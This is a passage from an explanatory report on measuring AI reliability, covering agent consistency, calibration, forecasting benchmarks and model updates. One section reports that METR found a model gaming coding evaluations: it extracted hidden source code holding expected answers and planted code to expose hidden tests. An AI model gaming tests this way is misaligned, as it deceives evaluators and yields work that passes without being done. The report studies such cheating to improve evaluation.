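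Other measures track whether an agent took the same kinds of action on each run, took them in the same order, and used similar amounts of time and money. An agent that spends 50 times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

Robustness is accuracy under some disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are failing tools, data in a different format, and reworded instructions with the same meaning. Predictability concerns how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

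Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the breaches are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Averaging these can hide the difference between the two file agents. Suppose each breaks a rule on a fifth of its tasks. If every violation is minor, the safety score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. If one violation in ten is instead a permanent deletion, with a severity of 1, the score falls only to 0.935. The weights are also debatable. An AI judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions place exposing personal data at 6 to 8, which the study counts as medium.

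Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. Aviation regulators go further and set a separate target for each class of hazard, requiring catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A record based on their approach would count violations separately at each level of severity and never average them.

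### Fifteen models over two years

The study applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. In tau-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

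Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever users could change it. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and tools that failed on a fifth of calls.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

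Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. They had more trouble with rewording that imitated ordinary users, with typos and abbreviations. This was especially true on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different web search.

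Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates than older models' was, but on GAIA the recent models were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules on tau-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

Part of the flat trend comes from how the overall score is calculated. Two-ninths of the score depends on how models handle failing tools and changed formats. Most models already did well on both, so that part had little room to rise. The low consistency scores are better evidence of a real problem.

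Errors in a benchmark's answer key also affect measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent had better predictability on the 26 sound tau-bench tasks than on all 50. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if its answer is marked wrong because of a faulty key.

The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and that it used only one set of supporting software for each. An AI system judged the safety violations, and the choice and weighting of measures were partly subjective. The agents ran with randomness set to zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would at the settings that give the best accuracy.

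Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy for now, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary if a model were always right, since it would also always be consistent and could safely claim complete confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

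Their own results partly support the objection. Reliability on tau-bench rose with capability, and larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety. An evaluator could reasonably expect a stronger model to be safer and more robust. Consistency is the exception, since only very high accuracy guarantees it. An agent needs a 99 per cent success rate on each run to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding five times out of five. Not every user wants consistency, either, since a brainstorming tool should offer different ideas each time.

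### Counting failures without their types

Even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach too favourable a conclusion if the log doesn't record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this with a driverless car's safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre the car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In the paper's invented log, it makes 50,000 decisions in one kind of driving, such as city streets on a dry day. Two are false alarms, two are misses and the rest are correct.

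Let p be the chance of a false alarm on any one decision and q the chance of a miss. If decisions are independent, the probability of the log is

p²q²(1 − p − q)^49,996.

If the log gives only the number of failures, the assessor has to use

(p + q)⁴(1 − p − q)^49,996,

which depends only on the total failure rate, p + q. Take two monitors that both fail on 8 decisions in 100,000. The first has 4 false alarms and 4 misses per 100,000 decisions, and the second has 7.9 false alarms and 0.1 misses. From the bare count, an assessor would find the two equally plausible. With the types, the log is about 410 times more probable if the monitor is the first one.

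Multiplying out (p + q)⁴ gives sixteen terms, one for each possible sequence of four errors, each a false alarm or a miss. Calculating from the count alone therefore averages over sequences that didn't happen, some of them more favorable to the monitor than the real one.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, should protect against this. But it cannot account for information left out of the data. Suppose an assessor was initially 80 per cent sure that the monitor fails on at most 1 decision in 10,000, and certain that no such monitor fails on fewer than one in a million. Salako and Muhammad's theorems then give very different results for the same 50,000 decisions. Given only the count of four failures, the assessor can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but given the log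 with types, the method guarantees no confidence in that claim.

This happens because the assessor's beliefs concern only the total error rate. They allow for a good monitor that occasionally misses a danger but never raises a false alarm, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 80 per cent on that monitor. The two false alarms then rule it out, leaving only the 20 per cent on bad monitors, and no later run of successes can restore the assessor's confidence.

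Few assessors would accept such a verdict, and they can avoid it by stating a minimum rate for each type of error. If the assessor is certain that false alarms and misses each occur at least once in a million decisions, the log that records error types again gives more than 99.99 per cent confidence. But the evidence for those minimums has to come from earlier records that listed the types separately.

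Even with separate minimums, the bare count can greatly understate the testing needed after a failure. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, with far stricter targets, the monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion decisions. If the assessor takes the type of failure into account, regaining 95 per cent confidence takes about 10 trillion more decisions without a failure, roughly a thousand times as many as the bare count would seem to require.

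If the log doesn't show which errors were misses and which were false alarms, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split, from four false alarms and no misses to four misses and no false alarms, and report the lowest confidence. If there have been no failures, a log that records error types and one that doesn't lead to the same conclusion. The clinic has therefore lost no information so far, with 300 cases and no serious errors, but its staff should start recording missed illnesses and false alarms separately before the first serious error happens.

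Someone also has to decide which of the monitor's decisions were right. When it allows a manoeuvre, it usually becomes clear within seconds whether that was right. But when it intervenes and the car brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without it. Doctors who treat a patient on an assistant's advice have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct, and their model leaves out severity and near misses.

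### What counts as a success

Changing the scoring rule can change a system's record as much as changing the system would. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task the model can complete half of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

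The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR produced three estimates from one set of runs.

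| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that estimate, Transformer puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24, far beyond the range that METR trusts. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

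The standard rule suits a customer who wants the work done as specified, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to them. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. The most generous rule largely measures how easy it was to cheat on the tests. Readers can choose between the rules only because METR marked the cheating attempts and reported the results under each rule. METR says the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might earn a different record under different instructions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

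### The fields of a usable record

A count of failures means little without the amount of work in which they occurred. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, illustrate this with reports from Californian road tests of driverless cars between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Zoox's left autonomous mode about seven times as often per mile (0.593 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.083 for Waymo's). Collections of stories about AI incidents do not record the amount of work done, so they cannot be used to estimate how often failures happen.

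Pan and colleagues want a log complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct each event, even if the operator has to protect sensitive details. Combining their requirements with the problems above gives a list of what an evaluator should record about each case:

- the case itself, or enough about it to assign it to a group (at the clinic, the illness and the kind of patient), so that others can recalculate the results for a different mix of cases
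- the exact version of the system, with its instructions, tools and permissions
- the exposure, in a unit such as patients, miles or tool calls, including uneventful cases and cases that nobody checked
- every attempt at the case and its result
- the correct answer, who established it and how, and whether they had already seen the system's answer
- the type of any failure, such as a missed illness or a false alarm
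- how severe the consequences were and whether anyone could reverse them, and any near miss
- any rule that the system broke, separately from whether it reached the right result, and the scoring rule that the evaluator applied
- the steps the system took, including the information it retrieved, the tools it used and anything it changed
- the system's stated confidence, noted before anyone knew the outcome, and whether it declined the case or referred it to a person, which Pan and colleagues count as a success when the system had too little support for an answer
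- what people did, including any judgement they made before seeing the system's answer and any correction afterwards
- the repair that followed a failure, with its date

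## What the system's stated confidence adds to its record

If the evaluator also records the confidence a system states for each answer, they can see whether it helps users decide which answers to check.

Two diagnostic assistants might each get 900 of 1,000 patients right. The first marks 150 of its answers as doubtful, and these contain 90 of its 100 errors. A doctor who checks those 150 leaves ten errors among the other 850, or about 1.2 per cent. The second gives every answer a confidence of 90 per cent. This matches its accuracy but doesn't help the doctor choose which answers to check. Checking 150 at random would find about 15 errors, and about a tenth of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

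### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated system says 70 per cent, it is right 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

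ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The second assistant has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, but ECE does not measure *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. The first assistant scores 0.92, and the second scores 0.5 because all its answers have the same confidence.

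The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, scored 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(accuracy_b − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part penalises poor calibration. The second rewards a system for sorting its answers into groups with different accuracy, and the third depends only on overall accuracy. The third part is 0.09 for both assistants. If the first assistant gives 40 per cent confidence for its doubtful answers and 98.8 per cent for the rest, it is perfectly calibrated and the second part subtracts 0.044. The table also includes a version of this assistant that is overconfident about the same doubtful answers.

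| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on doubtful answers, 98.8% on the rest | 0 | 0.92 | 0.046 |
| 90% on doubtful answers, 99% on the rest | 0.077 | 0.92 | 0.083 |
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |

A doctor might trust the overconfident version's "90 per cent", although 60 per cent of those answers are wrong. An evaluator with enough checked cases can correct for this by treating its 90 per cent as 40 per cent. That doesn't help with the last assistant, which gives every answer the same number, because changing the number can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

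*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the stated confidence of four language models was poorly calibrated and barely distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.27, but fell below 0.04 after the researchers adjusted the stated confidence using a separate set of questions. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, was only 0.53 to 0.60, little better than chance. *CALIBER* (2026) recommends reporting ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score.

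In *selective answering*, a system declines its doubtful cases or passes them to a person. Its record needs two figures, the share of cases answered and the error rate among them. For the first assistant these are 85 per cent and 1.2 per cent, though ten errors in 850 answers are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6 to 2.2 per cent. The clinic with 300 cases and no serious errors can't measure discrimination for serious errors, because it has none to compare with the right answers. It could test the assistant's confidence on milder mistakes, but would then have to assume that the same warning signs precede serious ones.

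### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The simplest way to learn how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it for a number. Another is to look at the probabilities it uses to generate text. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Long answers get low products, so evaluators often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. The score still depends on wording, so an answer that says "heart attack" can score low because the model might equally have written "myocardial infarction".

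A third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating −Σ p log p over the groups. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they differ more in meaning.

These methods can give different confidence levels for the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Studies also disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of the request for confidence affects calibration too. A record should therefore include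 both the method the evaluator used to obtain the confidence and the wording of the request.

Stated confidence seems to have improved with models that reason at length before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five such models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. The others also rounded more, and gave a multiple of 5 per cent in 91 per cent of their reports. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the stated confidence of four recent models had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, higher than that of agreement across ten samples for three of them.

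Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples may work better than using either alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. With the largest number of samples, the average AUROC was 0.81 for stated confidence, 0.79 for agreement, and 0.88 for the combination.

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign that they are right when the model keeps making the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when a frontier model gave the same answer to a difficult science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which methods based on agreement did worse than chance on such errors. This can happen because a model that always repeats the same wrong answer looks surer than one that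 usually gives the right one.

Reasoning may make this worse, even though it seems to improve stated confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A high probability on the answer's tokens could even predict correctness with reasoning off and error with it on. Althoubi also tried 280 combinations of method, dataset and model that used confidence to choose among a model's sampled answers, and none reliably beat a majority vote. A signal that fails at this may still be of some use for picking out the answers a doctor should check.

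### Why training can reward guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, three of them from OpenAI, blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one might give partial credit.

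They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90 per cent, a mistake costs nine points. Suppose the first diagnostic assistant declines its 150 doubtful cases while the second answers everything. Ordinary scoring gives them 840 and 900 points, so the second wins. With the 90 per cent target the first earns 840 − 90 = 750 points and the second earns 900 − 900 = 0.

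Plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and poorer calibration after it. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from rewarding guesses rather than other changes during the same training. Rewarding models for expressing honest doubt also means that users who want an answer to every question will get fewer answers.

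### Calibration in a subgroup and on new questions

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients whom the second assistant diagnosed with "90 per cent" confidence had common illnesses and 100 had rare ones. The assistant could have been right about 95 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, which gives 855 + 45 = 900 correct diagnoses. Its stated confidence would then match its accuracy across all 1,000 patients but be twice its accuracy for those with rare illnesses.

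*Group-wise calibration* requires stated confidence to match accuracy within each group that the evaluator names. These groups can overlap, as with women, patients over 80 and patients with rare illnesses. But the evaluator needs enough checked cases in each group, and the test can miss poor calibration in a group that nobody thought to name.

Stated confidence can also become uninformative on an unfamiliar kind of question. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables and found calibration errors of 0.35 to 0.64, against roughly 0.10 to 0.15 in earlier work on questions about text. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, but its stated confidence averaged 99.5 per cent and had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Training a model to report its confidence better helps only partly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized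 Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such training cut one method's calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, so the error on unfamiliar questions after training was about the same as the error on familiar ones before it.

*Conformal prediction*, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, replaces a single answer with a list that contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate, whether or not the system is calibrated. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability to every possible diagnosis. For each of 300 patients whose true diagnosis is known, the evaluator calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the assistant gave the true diagnosis. To get a 95 per cent guarantee, the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.95 × 301, rounded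 up, which is the 286th. For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis with a surprise score no higher than that.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 300, the surprise score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of 301 positions in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest 286 is therefore at least 286/301, or 95 per cent. A poor assistant can still meet the guarantee by producing long lists, so the record also has to include the length of the lists.

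The 95 per cent is an average over patients and over possible sets of 300 cases. With any one set, the true figure will usually be between about 92 and 97 per cent. It can also differ between groups of patients. If a tenth of patients have rare illnesses, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 77 per cent of them and 97 per cent of everyone else, and still average 95 per cent. Lists with only one diagnosis may also be right more or less than 95 per cent of the time.

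The evaluator could set a separate threshold for rare illnesses, but a 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 such cases to be useful. If only 15 of the 300 patients had a rare illness, the threshold would have to be the 16th lowest of 15 scores, which does not exist, so only a list of every possible diagnosis would meet the guarantee. The guarantee also fails when the clinic starts to see a new kind of patient, because the new patients are not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

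### Forecasting, where outcomes settle the score

Forecasting is a good place to study confidence because forecasters state probabilities before the outcome is known. But calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 per cent chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and half a per cent to everyone else. One of the five front-runners wins, which is twice the rate the second forecaster predicted, so that forecaster is worse calibrated but obviously more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099.

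The best-known comparison between AI systems and people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from public data, such as economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records like the elite groups in Tetlock's tournament. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the top system, made by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so the data give little reason to reject equal accuracy. A test with too few questions could also produce a high p-value, even if accuracy differed.

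The superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024. The institute says that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) has questioned what the market half of the benchmark measures, because its prompts include the market's own probability from when the question was set, ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus calculated that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying that probability. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without it, close to the 50 they would get by always forecasting 50 per cent. With it they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have got by copying it. Cassi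 AI's system and the superforecasters scored higher than they would have by copying.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did worse than the market and none reliably did better. That test is harder than the post's wording suggests, because the benchmark scores forecasts against the market's probability on the due date, which nobody had seen when the questions were set. Still, a high score on these questions may mostly reflect the judgement of the market's traders.

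In each of four quarterly contests between 2024 and 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of its best human forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), though in one contest the margin could have been chance. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake these professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and systems entered, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions ran for about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose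 author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions. The win is good evidence that AI can compete with skilled amateurs over a few months, but much weaker evidence about which system is best, because with so many entrants the winner was probably lucky as well as good.

### Leakage in backtests

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often *backtest* a model by asking it about past events as though they were still in the future. This gives thousands of scored forecasts in a day, but the answers can leak to the model in several ways.

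Paleka and colleagues show that a model can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a backtest. If a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a model can work out that she did not, because the question has already been settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had this kind of flaw. Search results can also reflect later events, even when they are limited by date. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Models may also know about events after their official training cutoff, and may have read the human forecasts that they are supposed to match.

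Even a small amount of leakage can improve a Brier score substantially. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a leak-free forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If the forecast moves a fraction w of the distance, the remaining error is (1 − w) times as large and the Brier score is (1 − w)² times as large. For example, a leak-free forecast that gives 60 per cent to an event that then happens scores 0.4² = 0.16. If leakage moves that forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 80 per cent and the score falls to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the way to the score of 0 that knowing the outcome would give.

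The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of comparison on five leading models, using only events too recent for any of them to have seen, and four still showed the supposed signs of leakage. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, so they do better on the earlier questions even without leakage. The researchers suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training ended before the events. Their tests found one clear sign of leakage in frontier models and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five others that had looked suspicious, though the tests could have missed a small leak.

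### How many questions a comparison needs

Forecasters near the top of a leaderboard often differ by 0.01 or less in Brier score. To find out how many questions it takes to confirm such a gap, the evaluator scores both forecasters on the same questions and takes the difference on each one. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80 per cent chance (the *power*) of detecting a real one. These correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of questions is

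n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42², or about 1,760.

*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test on 64 market questions, which the system's developers considered too few. By the same formula, 64 questions are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more, half of a typical score of 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 7,000 questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but one event can settle many of them. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between the differences within a group, the evaluator would need more questions, about 6,500, to confirm a gap of 0.01.

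When the answers to many questions depend on one event, scoring can also reward forecasters who gamble on that event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, before the 2024 American election, answers every question about 2025 as if one party had already won. Half the time this forecaster does very well and may rank first, ahead of others who honestly allowed for both results. Testing across several periods would expose the gamble.

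The two forecasters must also answer the same questions, because Brier scores depend on which questions are asked. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.25 on questions that are a coin toss and 0.0475 on events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster can therefore look five times better by choosing the second kind.

### Advice that nobody can check

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a commercial AI forecaster that was asked whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it put the chance at 7 per cent. Nobody can score that answer for years, and even then a single outcome will provide little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. If infections don't halve, a forecaster who had said 20 per cent will look almost as good.

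The case for taking the 7 per cent seriously is that the same system has done well on questions that did resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses how much of that success carries over to other questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether a crash would become more or less likely if one party won an election. Causal questions are even harder to score, because only one party wins and nobody sees what the other would have done. The institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

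Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some experts see this as one large mistake that affected many related questions, and others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies doesn't suit the field. Either way, a good average score across politics, sport and economics would not have revealed the problem.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to learn about longer ones. Researchers could study which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate short-term forecasts, then apply the lesson to longer ones if people can understand it and judge whether it should hold over decades. They could also instruct a system to mislead its users subtly and see whether the users notice. Users who fall for bad short-term advice have little reason to trust their own judgment of long-term advice.

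An evaluator can apply the same idea to a single piece of advice by asking for probabilities of events that should happen before the final outcome. The forecast about respiratory infections depended partly on how soon a treatment could get through clinical trials, which can be checked. Being wrong about the trials would count against the forecast, but being right would support it only a little, because the forecaster could still be wrong about whether people would use a nasal spray every day.

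## When a record stops applying: new versions, new settings and unobserved use

The clinic's 300 cases come from one version of the assistant, which one group of staff used on one population of patients. Suppose the supplier puts a newer model inside the product but keeps the name. The evaluator then has to decide how much the old cases still count, if at all.

### What can change before the next case

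The 1 per cent bound on the assistant's failure rate depends on several assumptions, and different changes break different ones. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The rest of the product is the instructions and tools that the supplier adds to the model.

| What changes | Example at the clinic | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier installs a retrained model | The failure rate on each kind of patient stays the same |
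| Instructions and tools | The assistant starts to consult a new drug database | The same, and also independence, since one faulty tool can spoil many cases |
| Users | New staff write shorter notes, or stop questioning the assistant | Inputs resemble the earlier ones, and the checks still catch errors |
| Case mix | The clinic begins to admit children | The operational profile stays the same |
| Whether the case looks like a test | The evaluator uses tidy invented cases | Checked cases represent unchecked ones |

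A change in case mix is the easiest to correct for, by recalculating the overall figure from the figures for each kind of patient. New weights can change the assistant's accuracy on every kind of patient at once, leaving no reliable figures to recalculate from.

Changes also tend to happen together. If an update makes the assistant faster, doctors may start using it for patients they previously diagnosed alone, so the model, the users' habits and the case mix all change in the same month.

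### When past operation counts in safety engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A chemical plant might want to use a familiar pressure sensor in a safety system even though nobody has assessed the sensor against the relevant standard. *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from the 61508 Association, explains that the standards allow this only if the equipment is "proven in use" or has a history of "prior use". The first term comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, and the second from the related IEC 61511. The end user, not the manufacturer, must ensure that the whole safety system complies.

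According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, describes a slightly looser rule, in which the claim also needs analysis and testing if the earlier conditions differed in any way. It adds that a good history cannot replace certain other requirements, such as calculating how often random hardware faults will cause a dangerous failure.

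A software specification from the standards body IEC (2016) covers only functions at safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the lower half of a four-level scale. It exists because engineers often prefer reusing existing software to writing their own, and IEC notes that the new application may differ slightly from the one for which the software was first specified.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, lists the proven in use argument among its supporting processes, along with configuration management and change management (ISO, 2018). The guidance in the previous edition gives an example of defining the candidate, analysing what has changed and then setting target values (ISO, 2012). An engineer therefore has to account for changes before citing operating history.

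A new version can void the claim because the old results are no longer a sample from the process the engineer wants to predict. Salako and colleagues accept that reasoning but call the rule too harsh. They write that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though less so. It is hard to say how much less relevant it becomes.

The strict rule, under which each update starts a new record, is easier to justify for a retrained language model than for a conventional program. A programmer who alters one function can often show which other functions it affects, but nobody can yet do this for a model whose weights have all moved slightly. Salako and Muhammad apply the strict rule in their example of a driverless car's log, which tags each decision with the software version and the driving conditions. Their assessor analyses one slice of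 the log at a time, such as version 5.2 in the city on a dry day, and an update starts a new slice.

### The failure rate before and after an update

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between keeping the old record and discarding it. It uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. Zhao and colleagues extended it to two unknown failure rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor has to state how confident they are in a limit on the old version's failure rate, for example 80 per cent sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 cases, and give a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

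Suppose the clinic's evaluator sets φ at 90 per cent. For the claim that the new version fails on fewer than 1 per cent of cases, the least favourable prior contains only three possibilities:

- both versions fail once in 10,000 cases (70 per cent)
- both versions fail on just over 1 per cent of cases (20 per cent)
- the old version practically never fails, and the new one fails on just over 1 per cent (10 per cent).

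The 20 per cent is the evaluator's doubt about the old version, and the 10 per cent is the doubt about the update. In the worst case the two doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 30 per cent. The worst case also assumes that the harmful update follows an excellent old version, because a clean record for the old version then does nothing to rule out a harmful update.

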